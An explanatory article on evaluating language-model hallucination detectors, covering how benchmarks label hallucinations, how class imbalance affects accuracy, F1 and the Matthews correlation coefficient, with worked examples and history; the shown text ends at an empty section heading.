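# Binary and graded hallucination labels, class imbalance and the choice of evaluation metric

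## What do hallucination labels record, and what is a detector scored on?

A hallucination is content in a language model's output that is false or that the source does not support. The source may be a document to summarize, a sentence to translate, or a passage retrieved by a search tool. A hallucination detector is a method that flags outputs containing hallucinations or gives outputs a hallucination score. Researchers test detectors on benchmarks, collections of model outputs with labels, usually from human annotators. A detector's measured performance depends partly on what the labels record and on the metric used to compare them with the detector's output.

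*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from several benchmarks. One response lists the "chromoflare device" among the great inventions of the twentieth century. No such device exists, so the claim is false. Another summarizes a news report and puts the number of dead attackers at four, but the report gives three, so the source does not support the claim.

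A claim can also be true and still count as a hallucination. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of summaries, describes a hypothetical passage which states that water has a smell. A summary that calls water odorless is correct about the world but unfaithful to the passage, so FaithBench counts it as a hallucination.

Benchmarks define hallucination differently. *HalOmi* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2023), a translation benchmark, limits the term to content completely unrelated to the input and keeps ordinary mistranslations separate. Liu and colleagues use a much broader definition that includes violations of explicit instructions. In their data, an answer about biosensors counts as hallucinated because it contains spaces, which the user had forbidden. A detector's good score on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence that it will do well on a benchmark with a different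 definition.

### From a score to a decision

Some detectors output only a yes or a no. Others choose a level. In *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026), a language model rates the severity of risks in medical answers from 0 to 5. Many detectors output a continuous score. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) trained a detector that gives each token (a word or piece of a word) a number between 0 and 1. Dale and colleagues tested, among other things, the log-probability that the translation model had assigned to its own output, on the idea that an improbable translation is more likely to be a hallucination.

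A detector turns scores into decisions by flagging every item that scores above a threshold. Min and colleagues set the threshold at 0.5 for tokens, and Liu and colleagues flag a response when the detector estimates the probability of a hallucination to be above 0.5.

The midpoint of the probability scale is a natural threshold only if the probabilities match how often hallucinations actually occur, and often they don't. Liu and colleagues found that gpt-6-sol, a general-purpose OpenAI model, stated a confidence of at least 0.9 for 88% of its decisions, and that these included 69% of its errors. A log-probability has no midpoint, so somebody has to pick a threshold. Each threshold turns the scores into a different yes-or-no detector, and a lower one catches more hallucinations but raises more false alarms.

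### What the labels record

The simplest label is binary and marks an output as hallucinated or not. For the SHROOM competition, Mickus, Zosa and colleagues (2024), in *SemEval-2024 Task 6*, had five annotators judge each of 4,000 outputs and took the majority answer as the label. They also kept a soft label, the share of annotators who found a hallucination, which is 0.4 if two of the five found one.

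A label of 0.4 measures disagreement among annotators, not how mild the hallucination is. All five annotators can agree that a trivial slip is a hallucination, yet split over a serious claim because its wording is ambiguous. For one SHROOM item, the answer depended on whether "cigarette" can cover anything that people smoke. Annotators split on 29–32% of the items. Mickus and colleagues wanted to learn whether hallucination is a matter of kind or of degree, but with so few annotators per item they could not rule out that a larger pool would have agreed more. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (Vázquez, Li and colleagues, 2026), which deals with text about images, attaches such shares to stretches of characters, with values such as one third and two thirds.

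Graded labels rank hallucinations by severity, but benchmarks define severity differently. HalOmi grades by how much of the text is hallucinated. Its lowest grade is for one or two hallucinated words, which Dale and colleagues call "word-level" and *OTTAWA* (2024), a later paper on translation errors, calls "small". A partial hallucination covers three or more words but not all of them, and a full one covers everything except perhaps a word or two.

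Medical benchmarks tend to grade hallucinations by harm. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, had doctors check clinical notes that a model had written from consultation transcripts. The doctors marked a hallucination as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or management if left uncorrected, and as minor otherwise. Somil, Saini and colleagues (2026), in *RxScribe Bench*, a test of how well models read handwritten prescriptions, use three tiers: invented medications, invented clinical values, and invented administrative details. They describe the third tier as "wrong, not dangerous".

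Other scales rank different properties. *CuraView* (2026) grades statements in hospital discharge summaries by evidence, from strong support in the patient's record to outright contradiction. FaithBench runs from consistent through benign and questionable to unwanted. A benign hallucination is clearly a hallucination but one that readers accept, for instance because it is common knowledge, while a questionable one is a case on which people disagree. The scale therefore mixes acceptability with disagreement, and "questionable" does not obviously belong above "benign".

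The extent of a hallucination can be unrelated to the harm it does. Somil and colleagues give the case of a dose read as 500 where the page has 50. Only one digit is wrong, so a scale that counts words would give the error its lowest rating. HalOmi's guidelines would probably not count such an error in a translation as a hallucination, because the wrong number still corresponds to a number in the source, which makes it a mistranslation. The judge's instructions in *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* use the three words "stop your insulin" as the model case of the highest severity. A model can also invent a clinic's entire address without harming anyone.

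The numbers on a severity scale only give an order, so a 4 is worse than a 2 but not necessarily twice as bad. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* therefore defines an answer's overall risk as its worst severity rather than the sum of its severities.

Error types have no order. Vázquez and colleagues sort hallucinations about images into invention, mischaracterization, misreading, miscounting and other, and whether miscounting is worse than misreading depends on what the model miscounted. Asgari and colleagues record type and harm separately. Their 191 hallucinated sentences comprise 82 fabrications, 56 negations, 33 contextual errors and 20 errors about causes, and 84 of the 191 are major. Types can become grades only after someone ranks them by consequence, as Somil and colleagues did with the fields of a prescription.

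### The confusion matrix

The common scores for yes-or-no decisions are calculated from a confusion matrix, which requires both the detector's output and the label to be a yes or no. A threshold converts the detector's score to a yes or no. A graded label needs a cut-point, the lowest severity level that counts as "yes".

The choice of cut-point can greatly change how many outputs count as hallucinated. In FaithBench, 39% of GPT-4o's summaries are hallucinated if only unwanted content counts, 52% if questionable content counts too, and 66% if benign content also counts. Bao and colleagues used the middle rule to score detectors. Soft labels raise the same problem. SHROOM required a majority of annotators for a "yes", whereas one SHROOM-Visions measure counts every character that at least one annotator marked.

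In a hypothetical set of 100 outputs, annotators labelled 10 as hallucinated (the positive cases). A detector flags 15 outputs, and 6 of them are positive cases.

| | Detector flags it | Detector does not flag it |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated (10) | 6 true positives (TP) | 4 false negatives (FN) |
| Not hallucinated (90) | 9 false positives (FP) | 81 true negatives (TN) |

The usual rates follow from these four counts.

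| Measure | Meaning | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | share of items that are positive cases | (6 + 4) / 100 | 10% |
| Recall (true positive rate) | share of positive cases that the detector flags | 6 / 10 | 60% |
| False positive rate | share of negative cases that the detector flags | 9 / 90 | 10% |
| Precision | share of flagged items that are positive cases | 6 / 15 | 40% |
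| Accuracy | share of all items that the detector gets right | (6 + 81) / 100 | 87% |
| Balanced accuracy | mean of the shares of positives and of negatives that it gets right | (60% + 90%) / 2 | 75% |
| F1 | harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 / (0.4 + 0.6) | 0.48 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. When positives are rare, a detector that flags everything has perfect recall but poor precision, and its F1 is therefore low. F1 also leaves out true negatives. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which the next section explains, uses all four cells of the confusion matrix.

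If a higher threshold makes the same detector flag only 8 outputs, 5 of them correctly, recall falls to 50% and precision rises to 62.5%. F1 improves from 0.48 to 0.56 and accuracy from 87% to 92%, but balanced accuracy drops from 75% to about 73%. Which threshold is better therefore depends on the measure, even though the detector's scores are the same. AUROC and PR-AUC, covered in a later section, avoid the need to choose a threshold by summarizing performance over all of them.

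Two detectors with the same balanced accuracy can fail in opposite ways. On RAGTruth, a benchmark of answers, summaries and descriptions that models wrote from supplied sources, Liu and colleagues measured about 82.7% for both gpt-6-sol and a much cheaper model from Perplexity. The Perplexity model missed 31.5% of the hallucinated responses and raised false alarms on 3.2% of the clean ones, while gpt-6-sol missed 5.9% and raised false alarms on 28.8%. The Perplexity model would probably suit someone who checks every flag by hand, but not someone who must avoid missing hallucinations.

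### What counts as one item

These rates are all calculated from counts of items, which can be tokens, sentences, responses or whole conversations. RAGTruth's annotators marked the stretches of text that were hallucinated, and Liu and colleagues count a response as positive if it contains at least one marked stretch. The test set then has 943 hallucinated responses and 1,732 clean ones, a prevalence of 35%.

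RAGTruth's class balance looks very different when counted by tokens. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports 13,277 hallucinated spans in the full dataset, with a mean length of 9.4 tokens, which works out at roughly 5% of the 2.3 million tokens.

In *BALTO*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) found an even sharper contrast when a small model answered questions about financial documents. On average, only 2.77% of a response's tokens were hallucinated, yet 94.7% of the groups of eight responses contained at least one hallucinated response. The second figure is high partly because it counts groups rather than single responses. If the eight responses were independent, a rate of about 31% per response would be enough to produce it.

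The share of positive cases is also higher when whole conversations are counted instead of single answers. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025) labelled 400 real dialogues of two question-answer pairs each. They found hallucinations in 251 of the 800 pairs (31.4%) and in 163 of the 400 dialogues (40.8%), so 88 dialogues had one in both answers. In the clinical notes that Asgari and colleagues studied, 191 of 12,999 sentences (1.5%) were hallucinated. There were 450 notes, so if no note contained more than one of those sentences, 42% of the notes would be positive cases.

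The "at least one" rule also gives the same label to responses with one hallucinated span and responses with many. The Perplexity model detected 57% of the RAGTruth responses with a single hallucinated span and 96% of those with three or more.

Prevalence varies with the task as well as with the unit. *Hallucinated Span Detection with Multi-View Attention Features* (2025) breaks down RAGTruth's test set by task. The share of hallucinated responses ranges from 17.8% in question answering to 64.3% in data-to-text, where the model writes prose from structured records. The table lists these figures alongside others from recent work.

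| Data | Unit | Positive cases | Prevalence | Counts from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical notes | sentence | 191 of 12,999 | 1.5% | Asgari and colleagues |
| HADTest, factual contradictions | response | 120 of 1,244 | 9.6% | Liu and colleagues |
| ROSCOE, contradictions in reasoning | chain of reasoning | 89 of 755 | 11.8% | Liu and colleagues |
| RAGTruth, question answering | response | 160 of 900 | 17.8% | *Hallucinated Span Detection with Multi-View Attention Features* |
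| Real dialogues | question-answer pair | 251 of 800 | 31.4% | Ren and colleagues |
| RAGTruth, whole test set | response | 943 of 2,675 | 35.3% | Liu and colleagues |
| RAGTruth, data-to-text | response | 579 of 900 | 64.3% | *Hallucinated Span Detection with Multi-View Attention Features* |
| IF-RewardBench, broken instructions | response | 1,600 of 2,294 | 69.7% | Liu and colleagues |

Few of these numbers estimate how often models hallucinate in ordinary use. HADTest contains errors that a model inserted on purpose, and Liu and colleagues then split them by type, which makes each type rarer. Dale and colleagues picked many translations that existing detectors had flagged as suspicious, because a strong translation model rarely hallucinates. Bao and colleagues concentrated on summaries on which detectors disagreed. The dialogues of Ren and colleagues come closest to ordinary use, but they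 date from 2023 and use that year's models.

The people who build a benchmark largely decide its prevalence of hallucinations. Changing that prevalence changes a detector's precision and F1, and generally its accuracy, but not its recall or false positive rate, provided that the positive and negative cases each stay as hard as before.

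## Why does accuracy mislead when hallucinations are rare, and what does MCC measure instead?

If almost all outputs are free of hallucinations, a detector can reach high accuracy by labeling every output clean, and can even score higher than a detector that finds hallucinations.

The English-to-Russian part of HalOmi, the translation benchmark by Dale and colleagues, is a good example. Benkirane, Gongas and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Translation Hallucination Detection for Low and High Resource Languages*, list 146 translations in this direction, of which 5 are hallucinated if every severity level counts as a "yes". (The main text of their paper gives 148 translations, but the 96.6% it reports for clean ones fits only the 146 in the appendix.)

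Take two hypothetical detectors. The silent detector never flags anything. The working detector catches 3 of the 5 hallucinations and raises 4 false alarms.

| | Silent detector | Working detector |
|---|---|---|
| True positives (TP) | 0 | 3 |
| False negatives (FN) | 5 | 2 |
| False positives (FP) | 0 | 4 |
| True negatives (TN) | 141 | 137 |
| Accuracy | 96.6% | 95.9% |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.50 | 0.79 |
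| F1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| MCC | 0 (by convention) | 0.49 |

The silent detector is useless, yet it has the higher accuracy. On the other three measures the working detector is far ahead.

### What accuracy counts

The silent detector, which flags nothing, gets 141 of the 146 translations right. Each correct flag adds one right answer to that total and each false alarm takes one away, so accuracy on this set equals (141 + TP − FP) / 146. A detector beats the silent one on accuracy only if it has more true positives than false positives, which means a precision above 50%.

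That standard is demanding when positives are rare. Suppose a detector caught all five hallucinations and raised five false alarms, a false positive rate of only 3.5%. Its accuracy would be 96.6%, the same as that of a detector that flags nothing. Yet a translator who checked its ten flags would find every hallucination in the set.

The silent detector has higher accuracy because it makes five errors and the working detector makes six. If a false alarm did as much damage as a missed hallucination, it would be right to leave the working detector switched off. But a false alarm usually takes someone a moment to check, while a missed hallucination may reach a reader who trusts it. Accuracy gives the two errors equal weight, and when clean outputs outnumber hallucinated ones by 28 to 1, a detector has many more chances to raise a false alarm than to miss a hallucination.

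The silent detector's accuracy also depends entirely on the data. Based on the counts from Benkirane and colleagues, it would be 96.6% for English to Russian, 72.5% over all 16 translation directions in their test set, and 28.3% for Manipuri to English, where 109 of 152 translations are hallucinated. The detector finds no hallucinations in any of these cases, so an accuracy figure means little without knowing what a detector with no skill would score on the same items.

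Weather forecasters ran into this problem in the nineteenth century. In 1884, John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of his tornado forecasts, which were right 96.6% of the time. Two months later, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been right 98.2% of the time (Murphy, 1996, *The Finley Affair*).

Tornadoes occurred on only 51 of 2,803 occasions. Finley forecast 100 tornadoes and was right about 28 and wrong about 72, so he made 44 fewer correct forecasts than if he had always predicted no tornado. His forecasts were still useful to anyone deciding whether to take shelter, because a tornado followed 28% of his warnings but only 0.9% of his forecasts of no tornado.

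### MCC as a correlation

MCC measures how closely a detector's decisions vary with the labels:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP) × (TP + FN) × (TN + FP) × (TN + FN))

The MCC formula is Pearson's correlation, the standard measure of how two quantities vary together, applied to yes-or-no data. For each translation, let x be 1 if the annotators labelled it as hallucinated and 0 otherwise, and let y be 1 if the detector flags it and 0 otherwise. Pearson's correlation is the covariance of x and y divided by the product of their standard deviations. For n translations, the derivation takes four steps.

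1. The mean of x is the prevalence, (TP + FN) / n. The mean of y is the share of items that the detector flags, (TP + FP) / n.
2. The product of x and y is 1 for true positives and 0 for everything else, so its mean is TP / n. The covariance is this mean minus the product of the two separate means: TP / n − (TP + FN)(TP + FP) / n². Writing n as TP + FP + FN + TN and multiplying out leaves (TP × TN − FP × FN) / n².
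3. A variable that is 1 with frequency p and otherwise 0 has variance p(1 − p). The variance of x is therefore (TP + FN)(TN + FP) / n², and the variance of y is (TP + FP)(TN + FN) / n².
4. The product of the standard deviations is the square root of the product of the variances. It also has n² underneath, which cancels against the n² in the covariance and leaves the formula above.

For the working detector, the numerator is 3 × 137 − 4 × 2 = 403. The denominator is √(7 × 5 × 141 × 139), or about 828, so MCC is about 0.49.

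Dividing MCC's numerator by the number of translations gives the number of hallucinations a detector catches beyond what chance would produce. A detector that flagged 7 of the 146 translations at random would catch 7 × 5 / 146 = 0.24 hallucinations on average. The working detector also flags 7 but catches 3, which is 2.76 more, and this excess equals 403 / 146. The denominator scales the result so that a perfect detector gets 1.

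### What the values mean

An MCC of +1 means that every decision is right, so the detector must flag exactly as many items as there are positive cases. The working detector flags seven translations, but only five in the set are hallucinated. At least two of its flags are therefore false, and no detector with seven flags could score above 0.84 on this set.

A detector with an MCC of −1 gets every decision wrong, flagging all 141 clean translations and passing all 5 hallucinated ones. It would still be valuable, because reversing its answers would make them all correct.

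An MCC of 0 means that the detector flags the same share of hallucinated items as of clean ones, so a flag gives no information about whether an item is hallucinated. Random flagging has an average MCC of 0, regardless of how common hallucinations are or how many items it flags.

Values in between are harder to interpret because they are not percentages of correct predictions. An MCC of 0.49 means that a straight-line prediction from the flags would explain about 24% (0.49²) of the variance in the labels.

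The formula leaves MCC undefined for the silent detector. The detector flags nothing, so TP + FP is 0 and the denominator is 0. The numerator, 0 × 141 − 0 × 5, is also 0. MCC is a correlation, and correlation is undefined when one of the variables, here y, never varies.

When empty cells make the MCC formula 0/0, MCC is set to 0 by convention. *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score* (Chicco and Jurman, 2020) justifies this by replacing the empty cells with a tiny number ε and letting ε approach 0. The ratio goes to 0 because the numerator shrinks in proportion to ε and the denominator only in proportion to √ε.

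A detector that flags nothing or flags everything has an MCC of 0/0, which by convention counts as 0. A detector that flags one translation at random scores 0.44 if it hits a hallucination, which has a 5 in 146 chance, and −0.016 otherwise, so its average score is 0. It would be odd to give a detector that flags nothing a better or worse score than that.

Sources agree less on what to do when the labels don't vary either. If a set contains no hallucinations and the detector flags nothing, Chicco and Jurman assign +1, because every decision is right. Powers (2020), in *Evaluation*, assigns 0 whenever there is nothing to predict. The choice matters to anyone who averages MCC over many small groups, such as single documents, because some may well contain no hallucinations.

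Chicco and Jurman also use a rescaled version, (MCC + 1) / 2, which runs from 0 to 1. On that scale the working detector scores 0.74 and the one that never flags anything scores 0.5, so readers need to know which version a chart shows.

### Swapping the names of the classes

Either hallucinations or clean translations can be called the positive class. Someone who wants to select trustworthy translations might choose the clean ones, and the working detector's confusion matrix would then have 137 true positives, 4 false negatives, 2 false positives and 3 true negatives.

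MCC stays the same. Swapping the names exchanges TP with TN and FP with FN, which changes neither product in the numerator and only reorders the factors in the denominator. Accuracy and balanced accuracy don't change either. F1 does:

| | F1, hallucinated = positive | F1, clean = positive | MCC, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent detector | 0 | 0.983 | 0 |
| Working detector | 0.50 | 0.979 | 0.49 |

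If clean translations are the positive class, F1 has the same defect as accuracy, and the detector that flags nothing again scores slightly higher. This happens because F1 ignores true negatives, which here are the hallucinations that the detector caught. When a dataset has few hallucinations, F1 is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper states which class is positive. MCC avoids this problem because its value is the same whichever class is positive.

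### Informedness and markedness

MCC also combines two simpler quantities, which Powers calls informedness and markedness.

Informedness is recall minus the false positive rate, or the share of hallucinated items the detector flags minus the share of clean items it flags. For the working detector, it is 3/5 − 4/141 = 0.57.

Markedness is the share of flagged items that are hallucinated (precision) minus the share of unflagged items that are hallucinated. For the working detector, it is 3/7 − 2/139 = 0.41.

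Putting each difference over a common denominator shows how they relate to MCC:

Informedness = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / ((TP + FN) × (TN + FP))

Markedness = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / ((TP + FP) × (TN + FN))

Informedness and markedness both have the same numerator as MCC, and the product of their denominators is the expression under MCC's square root. MCC is therefore their geometric mean, √(0.57 × 0.41) = 0.49, with a minus sign if both are negative.

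Powers describes informedness as the probability that a prediction is informed rather than a guess. C. S. Peirce worked out a version of this idea in 1884, in a response to Finley that Murphy describes. Peirce imagined that an infallible forecaster made some of the predictions and a random one made the rest, and he measured success by the infallible forecaster's share. The working detector has the same recall and false positive rate as a mixture in which an infallible detector decides 57% of the cases and a random one decides the rest.

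Balanced accuracy equals (informedness + 1) / 2, so informedness is the only component it shares with MCC. Unlike balanced accuracy, MCC also depends on how likely a flag is to be correct, through markedness, so it falls when false alarms outnumber hits. Supporters of the two measures disagree mainly about whether this is a strength or a weakness.

Powers shows that informedness, markedness and MCC are equal when a detector flags as many items as there are positive cases. Recall, precision and F1 also equal one another in that case. The English-to-Russian set has five positive cases, so if a detector flagged five items and three were correct, informedness, markedness and MCC would each be 0.59, while recall, precision and F1 would each be 0.60.

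### From tornadoes to proteins

The quantity behind MCC is much older than its name. In 1885 the mathematician M. H. Doolittle proposed a measure for Finley's forecasts that Murphy identifies as the square of the correlation. Doolittle's value was 0.142, which corresponds to an MCC of 0.38. Peirce's measure, informedness, gives 0.52 for the same forecasts. Markedness, which the meteorologist Clayton proposed in 1927, gives 0.27.

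Statisticians call the coefficient phi and often credit it to Udny Yule, although Franz Boas and Karl Pearson arrived at it independently. In *On the Methods of Measuring Association Between Two Attributes*, Yule (1912) used smallpox records to show why simple differences between percentages are not enough.

Yule wanted to know how strongly vaccination was associated with recovery in different places. In Leicester, the recovery rate was 11 percentage points higher among vaccinated patients than among unvaccinated ones. In two London hospitals it was 36 points higher, so the association looks much stronger in London. But if we compare vaccination rates by outcome instead, the association looks slightly stronger in Leicester, where the rate was 49 points higher among patients who recovered than among those who died, compared with 47 points in London.

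If we treat vaccination as the flag and recovery as the label, these differences are markedness and informedness. Phi, their geometric mean, is 0.23 for Leicester and 0.41 for the hospitals. Yule did not think there was one correct way to settle such conflicts. He also thought it very important that a measure stay the same when one group merely becomes larger relative to the other. Phi lacks this property, which critics of MCC have since emphasized.

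MCC gets its present name from the biochemist Brian Matthews. In 1975 he compared predictions of the structure of an enzyme, T4 phage lysozyme, with the structure found by X-ray crystallography. For eleven predictions of where the molecule forms helices, the correlation with the observed structure ranged from 0.14 to 0.42.

Chicco and Jurman report that Baldi and colleagues proposed MCC as a standard measure for machine learning in 2000, and that the US Food and Drug Administration made it the main measure in large projects on the quality of gene-expression analysis. In 2024, Benkirane and colleagues chose MCC as their primary metric for detecting hallucinations in translation because it gives a single, easily interpreted value and, in their view, handles class imbalance better.

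### The case for MCC over accuracy and F1

Chicco and Jurman argue that MCC should replace accuracy and F1 as the standard score for yes-or-no classification. Their main claim is that MCC is high only if a classifier does well in all four cells of the confusion matrix, in proportion to the sizes of the two classes.

Their most striking example is a set of 91 sick patients and 9 healthy people, with the sick as the positive class.

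| | Classified as sick | Classified as healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Sick (91) | 90 true positives | 1 false negative |
| Healthy (9) | 9 false positives | 0 true negatives |

The classifier has an accuracy of 0.90 and an F1 of 0.95, but its MCC is −0.03. It has learned nothing useful, since it labels nearly everybody sick and the one person it labels healthy is also sick.

The example shows that accuracy and F1 can both be badly misleading, but its positive class is the majority, while in hallucination detection the positive class is often the minority. If healthy people, the minority in the example, were the positive class, the same decisions would have an F1 of 0, which would show the failure as clearly as the MCC does.

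Chicco and Jurman also include a case in which positives are rare. A classifier finds 2 of 11 sick patients and raises one false alarm among 89 healthy people. Accuracy is again 0.90, but F1 is 0.29 and MCC is 0.31. Both are low because the classifier misses most of the sick patients. In this example, the closest to rare hallucinations, MCC is clearly better than accuracy but no better than F1.

MCC is close to F1 here because it approaches the geometric mean of precision and recall as the number of true negatives grows and the other three cells stay fixed. F1 is their harmonic mean. Once clean items are plentiful, correctly leaving more of them unflagged barely changes MCC. If 1,000 clean translations were added to the English-to-Russian set and the working detector flagged none of them, accuracy would rise from 95.9% to 99.5%, but F1 would stay at 0.50 and MCC would rise only from 0.49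 to 0.50.

A high MCC requires good results in every cell of the confusion matrix, in the sense that it sets a minimum for four rates. MCC squared is the product of informedness and markedness, and neither can exceed 1, so when MCC is positive, both are at least MCC squared. Informedness is never higher than recall or the share of clean items that the detector passes. Markedness is never higher than precision or the share of unflagged items that are clean. An MCC of 0.9 therefore guarantees that all four rates are at least 81%.

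The guarantee is weak at the scores hallucination detectors often get. The best average MCC in the study by Benkirane and colleagues was 0.43, and a score of 0.43 on a single confusion matrix guarantees only that each rate is at least 18%. Chicco and Jurman also write that a high MCC requires the classifier to get most positives and most negatives right, but this is certain only when the MCC is above about 0.71. A detector that flagged just two of the English-to-Russian translations, both hallucinated, would miss three of the five hallucinations and still have an MCC of 0.63.

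A detector with high recall and a low false positive rate can still have a low MCC if hallucinations are so rare that false alarms far outnumber correct detections.

Chicco and Jurman also computed the scores for every possible confusion matrix with 500 items, more than 21 million in total. Across these matrices, MCC had a correlation of 0.92 with accuracy and 0.78 with F1. The higher correlation with accuracy is no evidence that accuracy can substitute for MCC when hallucinations are rare, because the calculation gives every matrix equal weight and fewer than 1% of them have a prevalence of 5% or less. The correlation mostly reflects datasets where accuracy works reasonably well.

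### MCC between judges

MCC can also measure how much two judges agree, because calculating a correlation doesn't require treating either judge's labels as correct. *Seeing Clearly without Training* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used it this way for hallucinations about satellite and aerial images. Several models answered questions about the images and explained their reasoning, and three other models (Gemini-3-pro, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-max) judged whether each response contained a hallucination.

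The team tested each judge against the verdict of the other two, using only the cases where those two agreed. They reported accuracy, MCC and Cohen's kappa. Kappa is the observed rate of agreement minus the rate expected by chance, divided by the largest possible improvement over chance. For example, the working detector agrees with HalOmi's labels on 95.9% of the translations, but chance would give 92.1%, so its kappa is 3.8 / 7.9 = 0.48.

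| Judge | Accuracy | Kappa | MCC | 2 × accuracy − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-pro | 0.788 | 0.573 | 0.577 | 0.576 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.929 | 0.855 | 0.859 | 0.858 |
| Qwen3-max | 0.905 | 0.806 | 0.807 | 0.809 |

These figures probably overstate how well all three judges perform, because the comparison leaves out every case where the other two disagreed, and those are likely to be the hard ones. They also measure consistency rather than correctness, since all three models can make the same mistake. However, the team checked a random sample against human annotations and found the same ranking of the judges.

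The last column, added here to the published figures, nearly reproduces MCC. When half the items are positive, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is exactly twice the accuracy minus one. MCC is close to kappa as long as both sides flag similar shares of the items. The classes were nearly balanced, since the models under test hallucinated in 47–61% of their responses, although the team justified its choice of measures partly by class imbalance. MCC ranks the judges in the same order as accuracy and mainly changes the scale, so that chance is at 0 instead of 0.5. For the working detector on the English-to-Russian set, the same formula would turn an accuracy of 95.9% into 0.92, but the detector's MCC is 0.49.

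## Does MCC stay reliable when hallucinations are very rare?

Researchers often choose MCC because they consider it robust to class imbalance. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) lists typical reasons that papers give for their choice of metric, including one that describes MCC as a "balanced measurement when the classes are of very different sizes". Whether that is true depends on what "balanced" means.

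As the previous section showed, a detector that always answers "no" has an MCC of 0, and one that guesses scores 0 on average. Opitz calls this property complete chance correction. Of the measures in that comparison, only MCC and Cohen's kappa have it.

But MCC depends on how common hallucinations are, and someone who uses it to choose a detector or a threshold may miss most of them.

### How MCC changes with prevalence

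Suppose a detector with recall r and false positive rate f runs on n items with prevalence p and flags a share g of them. Its MCC follows from these numbers in four steps.

1. The set has np hallucinated items. The detector catches npr of them (TP) and misses np(1 − r) (FN).
2. The set has n(1 − p) clean items. The detector flags n(1 − p)f of them (FP) and passes n(1 − p)(1 − f) (TN).
3. The numerator of MCC, TP × TN − FP × FN, becomes n²p(1 − p) × [r(1 − f) − f(1 − r)]. The square bracket simplifies to r − f.
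4. The four sums under the square root are the ng flagged items, the np hallucinated items, the n(1 − p) clean items and the n(1 − g) unflagged items. The denominator is therefore n²√(p(1 − p)g(1 − g)).

Dividing one by the other gives

MCC = (r − f) × √(p(1 − p) / (g(1 − g)))

*The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy* (Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman, 2021) derives the same formula. The square root in it changes with prevalence, but the difference r − f, which is informedness, stays the same as long as the hallucinated items and the clean items each remain as hard to classify as before.

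The table applies the formula to a hypothetical detector that always catches 80% of the hallucinated outputs and flags 5% of the clean ones.

| Prevalence | Share flagged | Informedness | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 42.5% | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| 30% | 27.5% | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| 10% | 12.5% | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| 3% | 7.3% | 0.75 | 0.49 |
| 1% | 5.8% | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| 0.1% | 5.1% | 0.75 | 0.11 |

MCC falls as hallucinations become rarer because the share of flagged items, g, stops shrinking. The detector still flags 5% of the clean outputs, so g never drops below 5% while the prevalence, p, approaches zero. Once nearly all flags are false alarms, MCC is roughly (r − f) × √(p / (f(1 − f))), so cutting the prevalence to a quarter halves MCC. Only a detector with no false alarms avoids this decline, and its MCC approaches the square root of its recall, or 0.89 for a recall of 80%.

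The previous section's working detector catches 3 of the 5 English-to-Russian hallucinations and raises 4 false alarms. Its MCC stayed the same when the set gained 1,000 clean translations and the detector flagged none of them. If it flagged 28 of them, matching its usual false-alarm rate, its MCC would fall from 0.49 to 0.22.

A low MCC is therefore weak evidence that a detector is close to guessing. Chicco and colleagues give the example of a medical test that finds 100 of 101 sick people and raises false alarms on 5,000 of 99,900 healthy ones. Its informedness is 0.94, but its MCC is only 0.14. A positive result raises the probability of illness 19-fold, but only to about 2%. The test is good at ruling illness out, but positive results need to be confirmed with a second test.

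Because MCC depends on prevalence, it is also risky to compare MCCs from different datasets. In another example from Chicco and colleagues, one paper reports an MCC of 0.4 for classifier A on a balanced dataset, and another reports 0.3 for classifier B on a dataset with a prevalence of 5%. B is better, because it gets 80% of each class right and A gets 70%. B would score 0.6 on the balanced dataset, and A would score 0.2 on the dataset with 5% prevalence.

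The same problem occurs within a single benchmark, HalOmi, where about 3% of English-to-Russian translations are hallucinated, compared with 72% of Manipuri-to-English translations. With the same recall and false positive rate on both sets, the detector in the table would have an MCC of 0.52 on the first and 0.69 on the second. A difference of that size between two language pairs does not necessarily mean that the detector works better on one of them.

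### Removing the effect of prevalence

Opitz calls a measure prevalence-invariant if multiplying all the counts for one class by any positive number leaves its value unchanged. Doubling the hallucinated items, for example, doubles both the caught and the missed ones. MCC is not prevalence-invariant, but balanced accuracy is, because it uses only the share of each class that the detector gets right.

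Class prevalence does not affect any measure if one first rescales the confusion matrix so that every class is equally common. Opitz calls this prevalence calibration. For the English-to-Russian set, the calibration assumes that 73 of the 146 translations are hallucinated and 73 are clean, and keeps the working detector's recall of 60% and false positive rate of 2.8%. The rescaled matrix has 43.8 true positives and 2.1 false positives.

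After calibration, accuracy equals balanced accuracy, and kappa equals informedness, which is 0.57 here. MCC becomes (r − f) / (2√(g(1 − g))), where g is now the share flagged in the rescaled data. Its value is 0.62. MCC still depends on how many items the detector flags, which is why Opitz considers it harder to interpret than kappa.

Calibration makes results from different datasets easier to compare, but the calibrated score describes a hypothetical dataset in which half the items are hallucinated. It doesn't show how many false alarms to expect where hallucinations are rare. If a paper reports recall and the false positive rate, readers can work out both the calibrated score and the expected false alarms. They can put any prevalence into the formula above, provided that the new items are about as hard as the old ones.

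### Choosing a threshold by MCC

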